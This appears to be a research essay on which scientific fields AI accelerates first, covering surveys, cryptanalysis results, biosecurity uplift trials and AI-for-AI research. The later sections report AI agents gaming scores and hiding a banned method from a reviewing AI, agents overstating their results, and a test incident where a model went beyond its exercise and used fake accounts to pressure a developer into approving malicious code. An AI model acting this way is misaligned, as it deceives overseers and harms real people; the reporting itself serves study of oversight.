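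According to Hall, 44% of the 637 respondents said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. This is what one would expect if AI makes generation easier and leaves verification unchanged. Codreanu told Hall that the burden varies a lot between fields.

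The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and respondents had to remember what their bottleneck was two years earlier. The 44% is an average across all fields, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that any particular field moved before another.

In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI economists Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied behaviour as well as opinion. They analysed more than half a million research messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. An automated classifier sorted the messages by task, and reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. This suggests that people check more where a mistake would be harder to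 spot, although they may just ask for more changes when the work is complicated.

The survey that accompanied the study had about 250 respondents. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, they estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as efficient at work of the same quality, and nearly half had trouble checking the output. Almost all, 98%, expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that they were answering a hypothetical question about a discovery that would otherwise take ten years, and that the figure measures expectations. Because nearly everyone said yes, the answers also don't help predict which fields AI will speed up first.

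### Exposure to AI

Economists often rate occupations by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) applies this idea to research. Park's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), explains the method. Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and Lukas Althoff led the study. Jones, an economist, developed the model of research tasks that underlies part of the forecast.

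A language model assigned each of 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 to a field and to one of 7,262 research tasks. Separate ratings, also from a language model, estimated how well AI could in theory do each task. The 20% of tasks with the highest ratings had two to four times as much Claude use as the time researchers spend on them would suggest. The lowest-rated 20%, which included most of the physical work, had almost none.

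Exposure is therefore a good guide to where scientists use AI. Mathematics, statistics and computer science accounted for a larger share of use than of the world's researchers, while chemistry and medicine accounted for a smaller one. The social sciences also had a larger share, but without any visible surge in accepted results. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) stresses a similar gap between tasks, with use following what AI is good at rather than what researchers consider most important for discovery. Scientists in the study's survey ranked coming up with ideas as the most important activity, but it accounted for only 4.2% of ordinary Claude sessions.

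The study also puts exposure into an economic model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that if every researcher adopted current AI, output would rise about 2.0-fold in computing and statistics and 1.4-fold in chemistry. If AI could do everything except physical work, the gain would be 15- to 16-fold in some fields but only 3- to 4-fold in laboratory sciences, where about 40% of research time is physical. Jones's simpler formula gives a similar result for the laboratory sciences. If free machines did the other 60% of the work, research would speed up 2.5-fold under strict bottlenecks and 6.25-fold when θ is −1.

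These scenarios assume a gap between fields, so they can't count as evidence for one. The classifier also made mistakes. In a test on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels, it identified the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time.

Exposure and checkability are also hard to compare because the measures overlap. The database behind the study rates how well each task suits reinforcement learning, and the study uses this rating to help explain which tasks AI does well. But a task suits reinforcement learning largely because a computer can score the attempts, so exposure is partly a measure of checkability. Language models also produced both ratings, so any match between them may partly reflect claims by people like Wei in the models' training data.

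### Data, digital work and money

A forecaster at the end of 2024 could have used simpler signals than a five-part score. The ratings below are rough judgements about what that forecaster would have seen.

| Field | Good, quick check | Large stock of trusted answers | Mostly digital work | Investment in AI for the field | Faster by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Modest | Yes, sharply |
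| Weather forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Modest | Yes, steadily |
| Materials synthesis | Partly | Partly | No | Modest | Little sign |
| Drug development | Good but slow | No | No | Very large | Little sign, but too early |
| Psychology | No | No | Mostly | Small | No clear sign |

Investment was the worst predictor. Xaira, an AI drug discovery company, launched in April 2024 with more than $1 billion, while Harmonic, which works on mathematics, raised $75 million that September. Judging by these sums, AI should have sped up drug discovery before mathematics. This comparison leaves out the much larger sums that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spend on general-purpose models, which nobody can divide up by field. These companies did choose to train heavily on mathematics and code, but they did so because computers can score the answers.

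The raw volume of data is also a poor signal. Biologists have enormous archives of DNA sequences, but few of those sequences are labeled with their function. The number of trusted answers is a much better signal. Weather forecasting and protein structure had many, while drug development had only a few thousand approved drugs in its whole history. Psychology has plenty of published findings, but a model trained on them would learn from many that are wrong.

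The table's columns for checks and for trusted answers are almost identical because a field builds up trusted answers by checking things. Olympiad mathematics could do without a formal checker once it had enough solved problems, which suggests that the stock of answers matters more than the instrument at the moment of use. Someone still had to produce those answers, though. Separating the two signals would require a field with an excellent new check and no archive, or one with a large archive and no way to check anything new. Climate research is close to the second, and there AI has mostly reduced the computing needed to run existing models.

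The effect of digital work is easier to separate from that of checkability, because psychology and much of economics can be done at a desk. If digital work were the only signal that mattered, both fields should have been among the leaders. They have led in using AI, but there is no clear sign that they have led in results. This favours checkability, although faster progress in psychology would be harder to see.

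These signals also influence one another. *Agentic AI Scientists* argues that researchers with AI drift towards problems they can measure and already have data for. It cites Hao and colleagues' study of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. If scientists and companies choose to work on problems where results are easy to check, AI will make more progress there even if it would have been equally good elsewhere. The forecast would then come true partly because people acted on the same reasoning.

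### How well did the experts do?

AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected mathematics to be among the last things AI would master. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to collect regular forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and others. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

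AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast gets 0 and a 50% forecast gets 0.25. The panel's 60% forecast gets (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which is respectable. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't awarded the prize yet, but the question was about solving the problem.

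The forecast looks worse on timing. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over fifteen years is about 6% a year, and experts who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have put less than that on the first year. By the same calculation, the 2023 survey's 50% chance of AI solving such a problem within 27 years is about 2.5% a year. That survey was about AI working alone, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the experts seem to have moved in the right direction and not nearly far enough. One surprise can't show that a panel is badly calibrated, since events with a 6% chance sometimes happen.

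LEAP also asked how far AI would spread through the research literature in physics, materials science and medicine by 2030. It is too early to score those forecasts, and the scores will depend on what counts as AI use. Castro-Torres and colleagues warn that counts based on AI-related words mix papers that use AI as a method with papers that only discuss it.

A forecaster who relied on checkability would have beaten both groups of experts on mathematics, but nobody is on record as using it to forecast all these fields in 2024. Wei's essay came later and was about tasks rather than fields.

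### Where the order fails

The order did not predict the size of the gains. Mathematics and weather forecasting had the same overall score, and weather had better coverage. Yet mathematics went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis in about two years, while weather forecasts became somewhat better and much cheaper to produce. Scoring the quality of a field's checks doesn't measure how much the field can still improve, and chaos limits how much better weather forecasts can get.

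The bottom of the order remains untested. There is no sign that materials synthesis has gained more from AI than drug development, or drug development more than psychology, and their scores were too close to justify a ranking. The A-Lab dispute suggests that materials synthesis scored too high, because its best check still needed an expert. Lowering its reliability score from 2 to 1 would reduce its overall score from 1.7 to 1.4 and move it from fifth place to last.

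Broad field names also obscure differences within a field. In social science, AI predicted the results of well-documented survey experiments with some success, and in drug development it did best on a target that earlier trials had already tested. In both cases, the part of the field with trusted answers moved first, even though the field as a whole ranked low. Outside mathematics, this pattern has held up better than any other in the historical record, and it would have helped a forecaster in 2024 more than any ranking of whole sciences.

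## Does uneven progress favour attackers in biology and cryptography?

Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in codes, ranked third in the forecast, and AI did speed it up. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that an AI model had found a serious flaw in a candidate US standard in 60 hours, after the standard had survived two years of expert review. Finding flaws faster can do harm because some of the people looking for them want to exploit them.

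The worry that AI will mostly help attackers starts from the fact that an attack on a code is easier to check than a claim that the code is secure. One practical attack proves a code insecure, and anyone can test an attack by seeing whether it recovers a key they made up. No number of failed attacks proves a code secure, because security is a claim about every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of. People who want to show that an AI system is safe face the same difficulty. If AI improves fastest where it can test its own attempts, it should get good at breaking codes before it gets good at proving them secure.

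Defenders can run the same search for flaws and repair any they find first, so being good at finding flaws doesn't automatically help attackers.

They can also prove some kinds of security. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that a code called the one-time pad is unbreakable. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of binary digits as long as the message, and combine it with the message digit by digit. An eavesdropper who intercepts 0110 learns nothing about the message, because each of the sixteen possible four-digit messages would give 0110 under exactly one of the sixteen equally likely keys. But the method is impractical for the internet because the sender and receiver need a fresh digit of key for every digit they send.

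Browsers instead rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line. Its proofs are conditional. A typical one shows that anyone who broke the code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. A proof assistant can check that proof, but nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. Doing so would also settle a famous open question in computer science by showing that P and NP differ. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that people have found only a handful of suitable problems, and that too few people have studied even the older ones to rule out better attacks.

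Defenders are in a better position with programming errors. Once someone has specified what a program should do, a proof can show that the program does exactly that. Firefox already uses some cryptographic code with such proofs, and AI that is good at writing formal proofs should make them easier to produce.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method that lets a computer confirm that a message or website is authentic. Its designers had entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signature schemes that resist attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes in use today.

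Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, had several copies of Claude Mythos Preview work together on an attack on HAWK. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that efficiently finding a certain symmetry in the lattice would allow a faster attack, but they didn't know whether it could be done. One copy of the model dropped the idea as infeasible, but another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

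Outsiders could check this result easily, because the attack runs in a few hours on the smallest version. A second result from the same project was much harder to check. Claude made the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened form has 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, but the attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years. Since nobody can run the attack, people had to check the reasoning. Claude found the method in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct.

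Checking has therefore become the bottleneck for some of this work, as Green also found with AI answers to his own research questions. It also means attackers and defenders share part of the problem. A thief needs an attack that runs, which anyone can verify. A purely theoretical attack matters mainly to defenders, who want to know how much safety margin they have left.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's strength but reduced its efficiency, which was its main attraction. No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything and no attacker could profit. The designers lost years of work and NIST lost a compact option, but everyone who might later have depended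 on HAWK gained.

The forecast predicted accepted results like this one in cryptanalysis, but easy checking may not be the whole explanation. Green points out that the attack used only well-known tools and that the model had been more thorough than people had. Thoroughness and wide reading would also help AI in fields with poor checks.

### Failed attacks as evidence

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that NIST has adopted. The number of operations the attack needs grows much more slowly than experts expected as one part of the underlying lattice problem gets bigger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is no practical threat. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions,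 and older attacks need fewer. However, the group, which is made up of outside cryptographers, expects the method to improve and recommends using the strongest versions that each application can support.

Anthropic also reported that it had failed to find a better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or a better quantum attack on systems that use less regular lattices. The cryptographers consider this meaningful evidence that the less regular systems are secure.

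A failed search can't prove security, but it can raise confidence. Suppose there is a probability p that a code has a practical weakness, and a probability d that a search would find the weakness if there were one. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the prior chance of a weakness, p, is 10% and the chance that a search would find it, d, is 50%, a failed search lowers the chance of a weakness to 5.3%. If d is 90%, the chance falls to 1.1%. However, d is hard to estimate. Researchers can calibrate a model by testing it on codes with known weaknesses, and Anthropic has worked with three universities on a collection of ciphers for measuring how well models break them. But a model that finds every familiar type of weakness may still miss an unfamiliar one. The review group has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems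 resisted and how much effort went into each, because failed attacks can raise confidence in a system only if people know about them.

### Weaknesses in codes already in use

Two days after the lattice papers, US officials disclosed a separate, more serious discovery. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government systems, said jointly with two other agencies that AI companies had found problems affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

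Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 3 December that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The same day, NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to switch to them faster.

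On 5 December, the companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also brought forward the switch of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

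They did not name the algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that outsiders don't know whether the discoveries break any algorithm completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports two unconfirmed accounts. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, a very common form of elliptic-curve cryptography, was "broken" in the technical sense. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred something similar from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singles out.

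### Who gained from the December discoveries?

The US government benefited first because it learned the details while nearly everyone else could only guess at them. A codebreaking agency could in principle use such a weakness before other people replace the affected systems. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weakness, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. If it did, its silence deprived everyone else of years of preparation.

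Ordinary defenders were warned, but the secrecy that keeps the method from attackers also stops defenders from deciding which systems to replace first. Rival laboratories learned that there was something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026), and the two companies cite her view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument is persuasive about looking for flaws, but it doesn't settle how long to keep them secret.

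Whether repair comes in time depends partly on what the code protects. If a signature scheme fails, its users can switch to another, and a forger can do little with the old one after everyone stops trusting it. Encrypted messages are different because a spy can record them today and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the risk as an inequality. Secrets are in danger if

x + y > z

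where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the code, and z is the number of years until someone can break it. If medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs 4 years to switch, the old code has to last at least 24. AI discoveries may reduce z, and defenders can respond only by reducing y. For messages that a spy has already recorded, even an immediate switch comes too late.

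Fortunately, the switch was under way before the discoveries. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic. In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan, which deprecates the older RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). NIST has since promised a faster timetable. New purchases for US national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight technology companies backed the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

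Soghoian warns that a hurried replacement could cost far more than a planned one and knock important systems offline. Some old equipment can't accept updates. Ordinary software has a similar problem. Anthropic reports that models now find bugs faster than people can sort and fix them. In August more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In the same letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they call this period a "defenders' window" because AI can also fix weaknesses that have built up for years.

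Repair also requires something better to switch to. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) fears that AI could break the shaky assumptions behind public-key encryption in general. Computer scientists use the name "Minicrypt" for a world where no public-key system is secure but simpler codes still work. People there could still encrypt messages with a key they had exchanged in advance, but two strangers could not set up a secure connection online. Nothing published so far shows that we live in that world. The lattice results made one family of replacements look safer, so for now the evidence suggests that defenders who can update quickly have the advantage.

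### Biology and the missing quick test

Testing a biological attack, or a defence against one, requires growing things, measuring them and waiting, which software alone cannot do. The slow checks that hold back drug development should therefore hold back attackers too. How much AI helps attackers depends on whether they lack knowledge, a design or practical laboratory skill.

AI clearly helps with knowledge. In February 2026 researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported a study in which novices attempted eight sets of biology problems on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those who had only the internet, with a margin of error from 2.6 to 6.9. Experts had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. In a smaller trial that Anthropic ran in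 2025, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. However, a plan can get a high score and still fail in practice, because the graders judge only the text.

Design is harder to judge. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Generating the designs was easy, but finding the ones that worked took skilled people and experiments. The team started from a harmless, well-studied virus and had excluded viruses that infect humans from the model's training data. The result shows that AI can design a working virus, but it provides little evidence about how easily anyone could design a dangerous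 one.

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, all novices, were assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. They had eight weeks to do a series of harmless tasks that together resembled work with viruses. The judges didn't know who had used AI. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

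Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a large effect. By a rough calculation, the ratio between the groups' success rates could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little in the laboratory and much more on paper. Today's models are considerably stronger, so the trial needs repeating.

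AI companies have meanwhile been cautious. Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic technical education make such a weapon. OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biological capability that July, using a similar definition. Each company classified the flagship models it released over the following months the same way. Neither had shown that its models could give that much help. In effect, both responded to the asymmetry described earlier by assuming a danger they couldn't rule out.

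### How much certainty does an attacker need?

One argument that attackers will benefit first is that they can skip most of the checking. Unlike a drug company, an attacker doesn't need years of human trials or a regulator's approval, and doesn't care about side effects or consistent quality. A field that ranks near the bottom for new medicines could therefore rank higher for new harms. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway offers some support, since it killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon that was impure and crudely delivered.

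But the same cult is also the best-known example of attackers misjudging what they had made. It had trained scientists and plenty of money, and in 1993 its members sprayed what they believed was a lethal bacterium from a building in Tokyo. The bacterium was a harmless strain used in vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Attackers can do without a clinical trial, but they still need to find out whether they have made what they intended, and they have to do so in secret, without colleagues or suppliers who might notice a mistake.

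Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the Soviet and American weapons programmes, argues that practical skill is the main barrier. Much of it passes from person to person without being written down, and even large state programmes had trouble repeating their own results at a new site. The Active Site trial fits her account, since more than 90% of the novices in both groups failed. But a few succeeded using only the internet, and even a rare success by an attacker matters.

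Practical skill therefore still looks like the stronger constraint for novices, because skipping the last check doesn't help someone who can't finish the earlier steps. The argument about certainty applies more strongly to trained biologists, whom the trial didn't include. They already have the skill, and AI could save them time on the parts they know less well. Automation could also make practical skill less of a barrier for others. In a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions and robots carried them out. The project cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. Companies that rent out such laboratories can check who their customers are and what they are making, so they are also well placed to stop misuse.

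### Screening and vaccines

Companies that make DNA to order already do something like this, and many compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences before filling it. AI threatens this check because it can rewrite a protein so that the sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein may still work. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported using AI tools to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and running them through four screening programs. The programs missed many of the variants. After the developers upgraded their software, it caught on average 97% of those that seemed most likely to work.

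This resembles the HAWK case, with defenders finding the flaw first and fixing most of it before announcing it. The fix is less certain, though, because nobody made the proteins to see which ones worked. Screening also depends on what suppliers do in practice. In an FBI-approved test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of a dangerous virus. Still, good screening has an advantage over codes, because a customer whose orders are repeatedly flagged is likely to attract attention, while a codebreaker can fail repeatedly in private.

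Defenders face the longest delay when they need a new vaccine. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of a Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after the virus's genetic sequence became public. In the main trial, half of about 30,000 volunteers received the vaccine and half received a placebo. Covid developed in 11 people in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. US regulators authorised it on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence appeared, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened the wait by two days.

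Slow checking favours attackers when the defence is a vaccine, because healthy people will rightly refuse one that nobody has tested, and attackers have no comparable obligation to test. Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by doing some of the checking in advance. Moderna could move so fast because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. An international plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of an outbreak relies on preparing and testing prototypes for whole families of viruses beforehand, and AI could help choose which prototypes to test. Masks, ventilation and air filters need even less warning, because engineers can measure how well they remove particles from the air without knowing which germ will come next.

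## Will research on overseeing AI fall behind research on making it more capable?

AI companies now use AI for two kinds of research on AI itself. Capability research aims to make models better at tasks. Oversight research studies how people can tell what models are doing, whether their work is right and whether to trust them. The forecast ranked oversight research joint last of eight fields because it has so few reliable checks. If AI speeds up capability research much more than oversight research, companies could end up with models they have no good way to assess.

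Both kinds include some questions with quick checks and some without.

| Question | Kind of research | How researchers check an answer | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this change make training faster? | Capability | Run the code and time it | Gains on a small model may disappear on a large one |
| Does this training method produce a better model? | Capability | Train a model and score it on benchmarks | Expensive at full scale |
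| Which direction is worth a year's work? | Both | Wait and see | Slow, and nobody learns what the other directions would have produced |
| Does this training make a model less likely to flatter users? | Oversight | Score the model on test questions | Real conversations differ from test questions |
| Can an auditor find a flaw planted in a model? | Oversight | Compare the auditor's answer with the planted flaw | Real flaws may look different |
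| Would this model deceive people when it matters? | Oversight | No direct check | An honest model and a careful deceiver can pass the same tests |

Capability researchers can also track a model's progress as it learns to predict text by measuring its loss, which is how wrong its predictions are. A falling loss usually means a better model. Nobody can calculate a similar number for whether a model would deceive people. A model that has passed many tests might still do so, just as a code that nobody has broken might still have a flaw.

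### AI's work on AI

METR tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

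The trend is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be 12 or 62 hours.

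Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, though from a lower level. In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test-design result bears directly on oversight, because much oversight research consists of designing such tests.

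AI has also done poorly at some capability research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their write-ups overstated their results. The models could measure whether a method worked, so checkability alone can't explain this failure. But each measurement took a training run, so they could make far fewer attempts than a model practising on mathematics problems.

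In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work that no computer could score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

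A check can show researchers that an approach has failed without showing them what to try next. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. Those reviews included many of the objections that the human authors made later, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

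The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them, so its results can't be used to estimate a general success rate. A repeat on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same faults.

These weaknesses don't stop AI from speeding up capability research, because people can choose the direction and leave the engineering to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the capabilities of Anthropic's models are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own work probably accounts for most of the speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further speedup. Outsiders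 can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

No one has published a similar estimate for oversight research, so any comparison with capabilities research has to rely on experiments with particular oversight tasks.

### Alignment research with a score

Alignment research, which overlaps with oversight research, tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One of its problems is how people could supervise an AI that is better than they are at the task. Researchers study this by having a weak model teach a strong one, and they score the result as

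performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could get 80% with perfect teaching. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Anthropic had two researchers spend seven days on this problem with small models, and they recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days, sharing a forum and testing their ideas on a scoring server. They recovered 0.97 of the gap for about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical.

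The Decoder reports that the gains vanished in production on Anthropic's own models. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, the method failed on Claude Sonnet 4 because it exploited features of the particular models the agents had worked with.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later, more successful experiment, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round safety rules. Five agents worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

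The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, so a method that raised a model's result from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 scored 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of their product. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one benchmark.

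This time, for all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and also reduced nearly every fault under Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI stages conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using several different checks seems to have made it harder to score well without fixing the fault.

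Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the AI, because each person had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value.

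In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it raised the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use today's models to align their successors. But it is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

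The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, while a few tried to hide a banned method from the AI that reviewed their code. None of the methods Chen and colleagues report came from an attempt with confirmed cheating. They point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

These two projects fit both rival rules for predicting where AI helps first, because the work ran on computers and researchers had already found ways to score what had been vague worries. The experiments provide much less evidence about faults that nobody has learned to measure.

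### Alignment research without a score

In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left the model's internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

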